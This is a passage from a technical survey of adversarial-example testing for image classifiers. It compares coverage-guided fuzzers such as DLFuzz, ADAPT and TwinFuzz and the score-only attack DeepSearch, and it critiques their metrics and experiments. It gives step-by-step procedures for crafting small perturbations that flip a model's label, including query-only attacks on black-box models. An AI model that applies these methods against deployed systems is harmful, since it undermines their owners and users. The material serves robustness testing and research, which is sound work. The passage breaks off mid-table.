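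Sun and colleagues adapt a requirement from a safety standard for avionics software, that tests show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In their closest equivalent for networks, two images together cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if the first neuron switches on or off between the images while the rest of its layer stays as it was, and the second neuron also switches. This is closer to the structure of an adversarial example, in which a small change has an abrupt effect. But nearly all such neuron pairs lie deep inside the network, and most of the switches will never change the label.

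### An attack with coverage added to its objective

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the argument by changing two standard attacks so that they also raised neuron coverage. One was projected gradient descent, the iterated gradient method described earlier. The other was Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small perturbation by minimising its size and a misclassification loss together. To this sum they added a third term:

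minimise c·L(x + δ, y) + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σₗ D(outₗ(x + δ), U).

L is the misclassification loss, outₗ is the set of activations in layer l, U is a uniform distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the activations become more uneven. The term therefore pushes all neurons in a layer towards the same level and activates inactive ones. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000. At t = 0.2, neuron coverage averaged 17% above its original value.

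They ran the attacks on six image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two networks that predict steering angles. They did 2,095 runs, each starting from 100 images. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and attack success. They also measured naturalness, with two standard scores for generated images, and how evenly the model's answers were spread over the classes. If coverage were a good guide, these correlations should be strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or more (with the sign reversed for a score where lower is better).

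| Property of the test images | Strong and in coverage's favour | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Average attack success fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. The predictions became more biased because some classes already activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes images towards those classes.

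The abstract summarises this as higher coverage leading to fewer defects, which is stronger than the individual correlations support. A fairer reading is that coverage and attack success have no dependable relation. Most of the correlations were weak, and both of the strong positive ones came from a single MNIST network. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, coverage and success rose together at most thresholds, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. Averaged over the networks, the correlation was within 0.1 of zero for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. It was −0.38 for the other, Carlini and Wagner's attack at t = 0.

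Success also falls with λ partly because any extra goal, useful or not, leaves the optimiser less room to cause misclassification. Fuzzers like DeepHunter use coverage only to decide which random changes to keep, so the experiment bears most directly on tools that put coverage into a gradient objective, as DLFuzz does. For the others, it undermines the assumption behind the method but doesn't test the method. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that they found a lack of correlation, not that neuron coverage is useless.

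Other experiments had similar results. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) found that high-coverage test sets expose errors mainly because their makers were already searching for adversarial inputs, and that neuron-based coverage had no significant correlation with misclassification on natural images. Yan and colleagues (2024) held the number of images fixed and varied the share of adversarial examples among them. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but the neuron-based measures did not track it. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes in the test set, however, so they seem to respond to variety more than to errors.

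### Layer-wise coverage and its critics

One reply is that the idea of coverage is sound and the early measures were too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that neuron-based measures show little correlation with the quality of a test set. Their own measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), treats a whole layer as the unit and looks at how its activations are distributed. For a layer with m neurons,

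NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' activations over the test images. The network's NLC is the sum over its layers. It needs no threshold and no choice of k, and it takes account of neurons that vary together.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) doubt that this variance-based measure is a coverage measure. Coverage should never fall when the tester adds an image, but variance can fall. For example, two images with activations of +10 and −10 in some neuron give a variance of 100. Adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the set now tests more. Yuan and colleagues proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the images. The final value is 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first and 100 if it comes last.

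To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest value was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below on ImageNet. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the measure mostly reflects that layer, although it is meant to cover all of them.

Some of these problems are tolerable in fuzzing, because a fuzzer uses coverage to decide whether to keep the next mutant and doesn't need a reproducible percentage at the end. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still guide test generation, apart from the problem of falling values, and they did not criticize the experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used it that way. But falling values are a problem for small perturbations. An image raises a neuron's variance only if the activation it produces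 is more than about one standard deviation from the mean. A slightly changed image has nearly the same activations as its seed in most neurons, so whether the fuzzer keeps it would depend much more on the seed than on the mutation. This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured it.

The two groups also disagree about which images should score higher on coverage. Yuan and colleagues argued that a set of 1,000 images with adversarial perturbations that had not changed the model's prediction should score lower than the 10,000 ordinary test images. Only NLC ranked the two sets that way. The older measures reacted to perturbations that had caused no errors. Kim and colleagues reply that such images are useful because they lie closer to the decision boundary. They tested perturbed and ordinary CIFAR-10 images on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a model. The perturbed images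 exposed 46 faults, and the ordinary ones exposed 44. That difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better tests, but the result is evidence against treating them as worthless.

Kim and colleagues have the stronger argument where fuzzing is concerned. A fuzzer's queue should contain images that are nearly misclassified, but the older measures cannot distinguish these from images whose internal representation in the network has changed in some irrelevant way.

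### Guidance towards a wrong label

GradFuzz (2023) argues that earlier coverage measures widen the range of activations without leading the fuzzer gradually towards a misclassification. Its measure, gradient vector coverage, uses the gradient with respect to the weights between the last hidden layer and the class scores. As Guo and colleagues describe it, an image counts as new coverage if its gradient vector is farther than a set threshold from every vector seen so far.

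It is easy to see why this could work if the gradient is that of the cross-entropy loss for the seed's label y. With h(x) for the activations of the last hidden layer and p_c for the probability of class c, the part of the gradient that belongs to class c is

(p_c − 1)·h(x) for c = y, and p_c·h(x) for every other class.

Suppose a model classifies digits as 3, 8 or 5, and gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The factors multiplying h(x) are then −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the gradient is close to zero. A mutant with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 has the factors −0.40, 0.38 and 0.02. If h(x) has length 10 and hardly changes, the two gradient vectors are about 5.3 apart, so the fuzzer can register progress towards an 8 before the label changes. A second mutant with probabilities 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38 has a gradient about 5.1 from the first mutant's, so it can stay in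 the queue as a separate route to a misclassification. If a mutation changes the activations of many hidden neurons but leaves the model certain of a 3, the gradient stays near zero and the fuzzer ignores the mutant.

Under that assumption, the measure also takes little compute, because the whole vector can be calculated from h(x) and the probabilities. It needs access to the last hidden layer and only works for classifiers. Much of its advantage might come from the probabilities alone. A fuzzer that kept every mutant with a lower probability for the true class would get the same gradual signal, but that rule wouldn't favor keeping separate lines of mutants that move toward different wrong classes.

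### New coverage within a small budget

Imperceptible examples also require a small ε, which limits how far a fuzzer can move the activations. This limit can be calculated exactly for the first layer, where changing every pixel by at most ε changes a neuron's input by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose a neuron covers a 3 × 3 patch in three colours and has 27 weights of size 0.1. At ε = 8, or 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, its input can shift by at most 27 × 0.1 × 0.031, or about 0.085. If the neuron is 0.2 short of switching on, no perturbation within this limit will activate it. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by the full 8 levels typically shifts the input by only 0.016.

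Deeper layers are less constrained, since changes can grow from one layer to the next. The limit restricts fuzzers that mutate at random more than those that follow a gradient. A random fuzzer that queues only inputs that reach new states should tend to favour the mutations that change the image most. That tendency is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here runs one fuzzer at several values of ε and records the coverage at each.

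Some indirect evidence relates neuron coverage to perturbation size. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard attacks, which keep perturbations small, barely change neuron coverage, and that raising coverage in DeepXplore tended to increase the L1 distance among its inputs. Their own gradient attacks did raise coverage under fixed perturbation limits, but those limits were 0.1 to 0.3 on the 0–1 pixel scale (about 26 to 77 of 255 levels), far too large to be imperceptible on photographs.

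Vekariya and colleagues, by contrast, used fog, blur and lighting changes with no norm limit. Boundary coverage was 2–4% for the original test sets and 15–41% for the errors that the fuzzer found. Large changes evidently push many neurons beyond their training range, but there is no comparison with small perturbations.

The best evidence against a strict trade-off comes from *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which reported smaller perturbations than DeepXplore's and 1.10 to 5.59% higher neuron coverage. The two tools differ in much besides perturbation size, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when one tool is limited to smaller perturbations. It does show that higher coverage can come without more visible changes if the fuzzer chooses its changes well.

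The design of the search also matters. DeepSmartFuzzer looks for the series of local changes that raises coverage most, and stops a series when the image gets too far from the original. Within that limit, the search does not penalize distance, so it favors a change of 8 levels over one of 2 if the larger change covers slightly more. The limit itself therefore has to be small enough to keep the changes imperceptible.

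### What the choice of measure costs

Coverage measures differ far more in how much computation they need than in how much they appear to help. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven measures in the runs described earlier, and the table shows three of them. For every measure, the last column gives the k-multisection coverage that the resulting errors achieved on CIFAR-100.

| Guiding measure | Average time per dataset | Time on CIFAR-100 | K-multisection coverage reached |
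|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes | 126 minutes | 79.8% |
| Neuron coverage | about 19 hours | about 40 hours | 74.9% |
| K-multisection coverage | about 52 hours | about 156 hours | 75.8% |

The likelihood-based and Mahalanobis versions of surprise coverage took 148 and 152 minutes on average, only slightly longer than class dispersion. K-multisection coverage was slow because the fuzzer tracked k = 1,500 sections for every neuron, while class dispersion needs one distance per image. Part of this gap comes from the settings and the code, and a smaller k or the batched tracking that Zhang and Sui use would probably narrow it.

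On CIFAR-100, searching for new sections for six and a half days covered fewer sections than moving images away from their class centres for two hours. On house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-100, the search guided by neuron coverage also activated fewer neurons than the search guided by class dispersion.

The choice of measure made just as little difference to retraining. Before retraining, the models correctly classified an average of 2.8% of the errors the fuzzer found. Afterwards, they correctly classified 80.4% of errors they had not trained on, with similar results for each measure. Testers who want data for retraining can therefore use whichever measure takes the least compute. This result is only suggestive for imperceptible examples, because the mutations were large, and almost any rule for keeping images may find many errors when mutations are large.

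The experiment also had no run without coverage guidance, so similar results across seven measures could mean that all seven work or that none of them contributes much. Xie, Chen and colleagues' comparison with random testing does not isolate the effect of coverage guidance either, because DeepHunter's queue also lets changes build up over several generations. A fairer control would keep the queue and fill it with the same number of mutants chosen at random.

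### The dispute since 2025

By the time of Guo and colleagues' survey, 19 empirical studies had examined coverage-guided testing. Guo and colleagues link a dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about the coverage measures, and a recovery from 2022 to new measures designed to address those doubts. They conclude that, contrary to the original assumption, wider coverage of a network's internal structure does not necessarily find more errors, and that it correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness. In the comparisons they cover, gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided fuzzers, but retraining on the output of one kind of tool did not repair the errors found by the other. The fuzzers may therefore still be worth running alongside an attack.

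Guo and colleagues want future coverage measures to suit the purpose of the test, for instance by targeting regions where the model has low confidence. GradFuzz and class dispersion already partly do this. The survey counts eight studies of how coverage guidance affects the inputs a fuzzer generates, but still describes the question as insufficiently explored.

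## Mutation guided by the model's gradients

Under a small budget, making a mutant that changes the label is harder than sorting mutants by coverage. Random mutations rarely change the label, so several fuzzers use the model's gradients to choose the direction of each mutation.

### Why random directions waste the budget

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the earlier arithmetic for weighted sums to nonlinear classifiers. It proves that if an image has d pixel values and the smallest perturbation that changes its label has L2 length r, a perturbation in a random direction must usually be about r√d long to change the label, provided the boundary between the classes is nearly flat around the image. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the factor √d is about 388. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem's constants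 are loose for a single random direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a firmer figure for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise.

Even a little guidance greatly reduces the size of the perturbation needed. If a search can find the best combination of m random directions, the required size falls to √(d/m) times the minimum. When m is 1% of d, this is about ten times the minimum.

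*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random and gradient-guided perturbations on a standard ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. Uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value (about 8 levels) left correct predictions unchanged in 97.64% of cases. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, possibly with a different limit on perturbation size, cut the model's accuracy from 94.85% to 0.01%.

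Random mutation mainly finds images that were already fragile. The failure rate was 2.36%, but about 90% of the images kept their label under at least 99% of the perturbations, so most of the errors came from the remaining 10%.

A gradient gives mutation the direction it otherwise lacks. The fuzzer can follow the gradient of the loss, of a hidden neuron's activation, or of a sum of several such terms.

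Following gradients can find more adversarial examples than adding random noise, even when the neurons to activate are chosen at random. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, ran each tool for ten minutes on each of 20 MNIST images. On LeNet-4, TensorFuzz, which adds random noise, tried about 75,000 mutants per image and found no adversarial examples. Gradient steps that increased the activation of ten randomly chosen neurons produced about 35,000 mutants per image, of which an average of 192 were adversarial, and found at least one adversarial example for 17 of the 20 images.

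### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

DeepXplore takes its oracle from differential testing, in which a tester runs several programs that do the same job and treats a disagreement as a sign of a bug. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start from an image that several models put in the same class c. They pick one model j at random and follow the gradient of

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x).

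F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives class c, and f_n is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push model j away from c while holding the other models there, and the third raises neuron coverage. When the models disagree, DeepXplore saves the image and moves to the next seed. The method needs no manual labels, but it cannot find a mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually train their models independently.

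This objective is the reverse of what transfer requires. It rewards an image for fooling one model and leaving the others correct.

DeepXplore's changes are also deliberately visible. It may brighten or darken the whole image uniformly, or cover parts of it with rectangles. Pei and colleagues consider ordinary adversarial examples weaker for testing because they are limited to invisible changes, which restricts the kinds of error a tester can find.

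DeepXplore justifies its coverage term as a source of diversity, measured as the average L1 distance between the generated images and their seeds. In three MNIST experiments with 2,000 seeds each, turning the term on raised this distance from 238 to 283, from 195 to 253 and from 171 to 183, and the number of disagreements fell by about a tenth. This distance is also the size of the perturbation, so greater diversity by this measure is undesirable when the changes need to be small.

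### DLFuzz step by step

DLFuzz needs only one model, because it compares each mutant's label with that of the original image. Its objective is

(c₁ + … + c_k) − c + λ·(n₁ + … + n_m),

where c is the probability of the original class, c₁ to c_k are those of the next most likely classes, and n₁ to n_m are the activations of chosen neurons. The defaults are k = 4 and m = 10.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a school bus a probability of 0.90 for the right class and 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for the next four. The label part of the objective is 0.08 − 0.90 = −0.82. After some mutation, the probabilities might be 0.40 for the right class and 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for the next four, which raises the label part to 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The network still classifies the picture as a school bus, but the fuzzer has made measurable progress.

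The loop works as follows:

1. Take a seed from the list, which at first contains only the original image.
2. Run the network, note the runner-up classes and select the ten neurons.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels and turn it into a perturbation, for instance by keeping only the signs.
4. Add the perturbation to the image, up to three times by default.
5. After each step, add the mutant to the seed list if it has raised neuron coverage enough and its L2 distance from the original is below 0.02. The required rise shrinks over time, because new neurons become harder to reach.
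6. If the label has changed, save the mutant as an adversarial example and stop working on this seed.

As written, the pseudocode adds the same perturbation to the unchanged seed each time, so the second and third attempts would repeat the first. The steps are presumably meant to accumulate, as they do in the general version that Lee and colleagues give for such tools.

DLFuzz can choose neurons that past tests activated often, neurons that past tests activated rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons close to the activation threshold. The first strategy is the default, although it seems an odd way to raise coverage because those neurons already count as covered. Guo and colleagues justify it by analogy with software, where heavily used code may contain more defects. The four strategies performed about equally well in their tests on two networks.

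### The comparison with DeepXplore

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore in 2018 on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for MNIST, and on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. DLFuzz generated 135% to 584.62% more adversarial inputs, with perturbations 79.56% to 96.77% smaller. It took 20.11% less time per adversarial input on average, but 59.42% more on ResNet-50, where choosing among 94,056 neurons slowed it down.

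The percentages are based on small counts, since each network received only 20 images. For the smallest gain, DLFuzz generated 47 adversarial images and DeepXplore generated 20. For the largest, the counts were 89 and 13. Part of DLFuzz's lead may come from the stopping rule. DeepXplore moves on from a seed image after its first success, so one pass over 20 images can yield at most 20 adversarial images, while DLFuzz can get several from one seed.

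The comparison of perturbation sizes is even less fair, because DeepXplore shifts the brightness of the whole picture by design. It is also unclear what units the sizes are in. According to DLFuzz, distance is computed as in the DeepFool attack, which normally means dividing the length of the perturbation by the length of the image. DeepXplore's figure on MNIST was 8.26. Even the largest possible change to a typical digit is only about three times as long as the digit, so either DeepXplore's images left the valid pixel range or the two figures come from different formulas.

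DLFuzz applies its distance limit only when choosing which mutants join the seed list, so the adversarial images it saves can exceed the limit. On MNIST, the saved images had an average distance of about 0.27 to 0.28, more than 13 times the limit. Under DeepFool's formula, a distance of 0.28 would mean an average change of about 24 intensity levels per pixel, which is hard to call imperceptible. The ImageNet images averaged 0.010 to 0.017, or about 2 levels per pixel on a typical photograph. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 images themselves and judged the changes imperceptible, but did not test this with outside observers.

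### ADAPT learns which neurons to raise

Lee and colleagues found that no fixed rule for choosing neurons worked well on every network, so their tool, ADAPT, adjusts the rule during the test. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest 10%, and whether any test has activated it. A rule, or strategy, is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one per feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and ADAPT includes the ten highest-scoring neurons in the objective. For example, if a strategy assigns 0.8 to neurons in the last quarter of the layers and −0.3 to neurons that have never been activated, a neuron with only those two features scores 0.5.

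ADAPT starts with 100 random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. It selects 50 strategies as parents from the 300 most recent records. It first takes the smallest group that together covers the most neurons, then fills the remaining places with the strategies that cover the most individually. Suppose strategy A covers neurons 1 to 4, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 5 and 6. With three places to fill, ADAPT first picks A and C because together they cover all six neurons, even though B covers more than C individually. It then picks A again because A covers the most individually.

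To make a new strategy, ADAPT draws two parents, takes each of the 29 numbers from one or the other at random, and adds a little noise. It repeats this until it has 100 new strategies, then starts the next round.

The tests used LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 with 20 MNIST images, and VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with 10 ImageNet images at an hour per image. ADAPT found errors from 86% of the images, against 69% for the best competitor, which rotated DLFuzz's strategies. It also found 6.4 times as many distinct wrong labels as the other tools on average. DLFuzz's default strategy gave the most lopsided result, finding about 21,600 adversarial images in one LeNet-4 run, all from a single seed and with the same wrong label. Lee and colleagues explain that the most active neurons hardly change during a test, so the fuzzer keeps mutating the image in the same direction.

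These runs seem to compare ways of choosing neurons more than they compare complete tools. Lee and colleagues describe a general loop that only raises neuron activations, without DLFuzz's label term, and they ran DeepXplore on one model instead of several, so the errors are by-products of the search for coverage.

On three of the four networks, ADAPT learned to favour neurons in the last quarter of the layers, which may explain why it found so many adversarial examples. These neurons affect the class scores more directly, so raising their activations comes closer to attacking the label.

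### First-order loss

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, kept DLFuzz's label term but replaced the chosen neurons with a measure they call first-order loss. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the image moved again within the budget:

FOL(x′) = ε·‖∇J(x′)‖₂.

A large value means the loss is still rising steeply, while a value near zero means the search has converged, which usually indicates a stronger example. On CIFAR-10, examples from projected gradient descent had much smaller values than examples from a single gradient sign step.

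The formula leaves something out. The exact estimate for an L2 budget around the original image x is

ε·‖∇J(x′)‖₂ − (x′ − x)·∇J(x′),

and Wang and colleagues drop the second term. Suppose ε is 2, the gradient has length 3, and the mutant already lies at the edge of the budget in the gradient's direction. No allowed step can raise the loss to first order, and the exact value is 6 − 6 = 0. The shortened formula gives 6, so it treats a finished example as unfinished.

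Their fuzzer keeps a mutant that is within the budget if its first-order loss is either at least as high as the highest so far or very close to zero. The queue therefore contains both images where the loss is steep and images where it has levelled off. To avoid duplicates, the fuzzer also multiplies the normal step size by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each step.

### TwinFuzz's seeds and objective

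*TwinFuzz*, by Dai, Mo and colleagues (AAAI 2026), starts from adversarial examples generated with DeepFool, the iterated gradient sign attack or a version of it with momentum. It passes them through two filters. The first keeps an image only if the predictions of a "resistant" model, trained partly on adversarial examples, match those of a more easily fooled "vulnerable" model. The second drops images whose structural similarity to the original (SSIM, a score based on brightness, contrast and structure) is below a threshold. The paper does not give the threshold's value, so readers cannot tell from it how visible the accepted perturbations may be.

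The surviving images enter a queue, and each gets a limited number of mutations. The fuzzer mutates them along the resistant model's gradient to increase

λ·FOL + β·H + L_CE,

where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. Unlike RobOT, TwinFuzz only rewards a large first-order loss, so it favours images where the loss is still steep.

The other two terms, entropy and loss, can favor different images. With three classes, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give an entropy of about 1.10 and a loss of 1.08. If the model becomes confident in a wrong class, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, the entropy drops to 0.20 but the loss rises to 3.91. With β = 1 the confident mistake scores higher, and the even split scores higher only if β is above about 3.1. The weight β therefore determines whether the search stays near the boundary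 between classes or goes well past it.

Dai and colleagues derive the last two terms from information theory, but the derivation is shaky. It uses the entropy of the model's answers over many images and sets the entropy for any single image to zero, because the network always gives the same answer for the same image. A fuzzer that mutates one image at a time would normally compute the entropy of that image's class probabilities, which the derivation ignores. The objective may still work well as a rule of thumb.

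### What agreement can get wrong

Dai and colleagues reason that an adversarial image usually fools the vulnerable model. If the resistant model gives the same answer, it has probably made the same mistake. Here is the rule applied to three altered pictures of a handwritten 3:

| Image | Vulnerable model | Resistant model | TwinFuzz | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | keeps it | both |
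| B | 8 | 3 | drops it | only the vulnerable one |
| C | 3 | 3 | keeps it | neither |

The rule is meant to catch cases like image A. It treats image C the same way, even though the attack failed and both models classify that image correctly. It also drops an image that one model classifies as an 8 and the other as a 5, although both are wrong.

Comparing the predictions with the label of the original 3 would fix both problems. That label should be easy to get, because the cross-entropy term already requires one. A tester without labels could use the resistant model's prediction for the unaltered image, which would usually be correct. Discarding failed attacks before the comparison would also remove image C, but Dai and colleagues do not describe doing this.

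Their claim that agreement marks images close to a decision boundary is also doubtful. Two models can agree because both are confident, whether rightly or wrongly, so agreement alone doesn't show how close either is to changing its answer.

### Whether agreement is a test of transfer

For image A, agreement can be a small test of transfer. If the attack used only the vulnerable model's gradients, the image has transferred to a model that is harder to fool. If the attack used the resistant model, the image has transferred in what is probably the easier direction. Dai and colleagues do not say which model the attacks targeted, so it is unclear which direction of transfer the filter tests.

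The mutation step further weakens the test because it follows the resistant model's gradient, so that model is no longer an unseen target. The overview describes the vulnerable model as a reference during each run, but the description of the mutation loop mentions only the resistant one. Images mutated from a seed that fooled both models could therefore fool only one.

The paper's main result is accuracy under attack after retraining on the fuzzer's output, and it does not measure transfer to an unseen model. The "cross-attack" experiments use seeds from one attack and test images from another to check whether the defence carries over between attacks. Removing the agreement filter lowered accuracy after retraining by an average of 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the attack. The filter evidently selects useful training data, but the selected images may not fool other models. A direct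 test of transfer would run the final images on a third network that was not used to make them, and compare the success rate with and without the filter.

*TAEFuzz* (Ji et al., 2025), which presents a fuzzer, criticises existing test generators for finding errors without using examples made to transfer from a surrogate model.

### What remains of fuzzing

If λ is zero and the seed list never grows, DLFuzz is an iterated gradient attack with a slightly unusual loss. These tools are fuzzers because they keep a queue, produce varied output and use feedback from earlier mutants.

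The queue lets the search continue from several altered versions of one image. Random restarts of projected gradient descent ended with similar losses, so the queue is also unlikely to produce much stronger examples on the same model. It may produce more varied ones, which would matter for transfer if only some of them work on other models, but none of these papers tests that.

Variety also depends on the objective. For example, DLFuzz's default strategy produced 21,600 near-duplicates. ADAPT differs most from an ordinary attack in its use of feedback, because it changes the objective according to earlier results, while an ordinary attack keeps the same loss throughout.

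Some evidence suggests that these fuzzers find different errors from those found by ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues retrained models on examples from ordinary attacks, then tested them on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Accuracy was 18.64, 26.41 and 23.09 percentage points lower, respectively, than on new examples from the attacks. The fuzzers may have found weaknesses that the attacks missed, or they may have changed the images more. Distinguishing these explanations would require running both kinds of tool with the same perturbation budget, seeds and number of gradient computations.

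## Mutation guided only by the model's answers

Without gradients, a tester can still edit an image, submit it and see how the model's answer changes. If the model returns class scores, the tester can see from each query whether the edit helped, even when the label stays the same. If it returns only a label, the tester learns very little from most queries, because most small edits don't change the label.

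### DeepSearch pushes every pixel to an extreme

Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), in *DeepSearch*, present a fuzzer that needs only the scores. For a model with two classes, let f(x) be the margin by which the correct class leads, so that a negative value means an error. At ε = 8, each pixel i has an allowed interval from lᵢ, 8 levels below its original value, to uᵢ, 8 levels above it. DeepSearch works in rounds:

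1. Set pixel i to lᵢ, leave all other pixels alone, and query the margin. Do the same with uᵢ.
2. Note which end gave the lower margin, and repeat for every pixel.
3. Build a single image in which every pixel sits at its noted end.
4. Stop if the model misclassifies that image. Otherwise start the next round from it, with the same intervals as before.

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, one round finds the lowest margin anywhere within the budget. Moving pixel i from lᵢ to uᵢ changes the margin by wᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ), whatever the other pixels are, so the comparison gives the sign of wᵢ. The term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at uᵢ if it is negative. Each term depends on a different pixel, so the image from step 3, which minimizes every term, also minimizes the sum. If even this image keeps its label, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

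The gradient of a linear margin is the list of weights, so the combined image is the one that the gradient sign step would produce. DeepSearch finds this image without the gradient, but it needs up to 2n queries per round for n pixel values. It can skip about half of these, because once it has seen whether one end of a pixel value's allowed range raises or lowers a linear model's margin, it doesn't need to try the other end.

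For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might have the margin f = 0.03x₁ − 0.02x₂ − 2.02, and the input image might have x₁ = 120 and x₂ = 64.

| Image | Pixels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| original | (120, 64) | 0.30 |
| pixel 1 at its lower end | (112, 64) | 0.06 |
| pixel 1 at its upper end | (128, 64) | 0.54 |
| pixel 2 at its lower end | (120, 56) | 0.46 |
| pixel 2 at its upper end | (120, 72) | 0.14 |
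| both better ends combined | (112, 72) | −0.10 |

None of the four single changes alters the label, but the scores show which two to combine.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own margin. In each round, DeepSearch targets the wrong class with the smallest margin, since it is the closest to overtaking the right one. Finding this class takes no extra queries, because every answer contains all the scores. The fuzzer can also lower the log probability of the right class, as Zhang and colleagues did against adversarially trained networks.

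### Networks that are not linear

Zhang and colleagues argue that a network is close to linear within such a small budget, and that further rounds make up for the difference. This usually seems to work, but there is no guarantee. Suppose that two pixels interact, so that raising them by a and b levels gives the margin

0.30 − 0.02a − 0.02b + 0.005ab.

Raising either pixel alone by 8 lowers the margin to 0.14, so DeepSearch raises both, and the margin goes back to 0.30. In the second round it lowers both and gets 0.94. From then on it alternates between these two images. Raising one pixel and lowering the other gives a margin of −0.02, which is a misclassification. The fuzzer queries both such images in the second round, but the pseudocode misses them because it only checks the label of the combined image. An interaction this strong is unlikely within 8 levels, but an implementation should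 check the label on every query, since that requires no extra queries.

### Shrinking the perturbation after a success

The first adversarial image uses the whole budget, because every pixel sits at one end of its interval. DeepSearch then shrinks the intervals, moves each pixel to the matching new end, and uses bisection to find the smallest distance at which the image still fools the model. In the two-pixel linear example, it would try 4 levels (margin 0.10), then 6 (0.00, on the boundary), then 7 (−0.05), and settle on the image (113, 71).

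For a linear classifier, no smaller perturbation works. The signs of the weights do not depend on the size of the intervals, so the same combination of interval ends gives the lowest margin at every budget. For other networks, a different combination may work at a smaller distance. DeepSearch therefore searches again within the reduced budget and bisects after each success, until a search fails.

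### Moving neighbouring pixels together

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and the 224 × 224 photograph mentioned earlier has 150,528. To avoid querying the model once for each value, DeepSearch divides the image into square blocks and moves all the pixels in a block in the same direction. It starts from a copy with every pixel at the lower end of its allowed range, so it needs only one query per block to test whether raising the pixel values helps. If a pass over all the blocks fails, DeepSearch splits each block into four and tries again, down to single pixels if necessary.

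Starting with 4 × 4 blocks instead of single pixels cut the average number of queries against undefended networks from 462 to 247 on CIFAR-10 and from 742 to 229 on SVHN (photographed house numbers). Against adversarially trained networks, the average fell from 2,292 to 963 on CIFAR-10 and from 3,143 to 1,808 on SVHN. On ImageNet, the attack needed 765 queries with 8 × 8 blocks, 533 with 32 × 32 blocks and 580 with 128 × 128 blocks. The initial block size had almost no effect on the success rate.

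The median on CIFAR-10 was 196 queries. If the fuzzer treats the three colours separately, a CIFAR-10 image has 192 blocks of 4 × 4, so a typical successful attack probably needed just one pass at the coarsest setting. Such a coarse perturbation may be easier to see than its L∞ norm suggests, because neighbouring blocks whose values change in opposite directions leave straight edges in smooth areas such as sky. Zhang and colleagues did not test this with observers.

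### Results against four other attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSearch with four attacks that were then among the best against models that return scores. QL-NES estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed copies and follows it. Bandits does the same but assumes that the gradient changes little between steps and between neighbouring pixels. SimBA picks random vectors from a fixed set and adds or subtracts them. DeepSearch takes its block scheme from Parsimonious, which also sets every pixel to one end of its interval but chooses the ends by combinatorial optimisation.

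Each attack used ε = 8 and 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet and 20,000 on the other two datasets. The table shows the results on undefended networks. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of queries per success and the average L∞ distance as a percentage of the image's largest pixel value.

| Attack | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
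|---|---|---|---|
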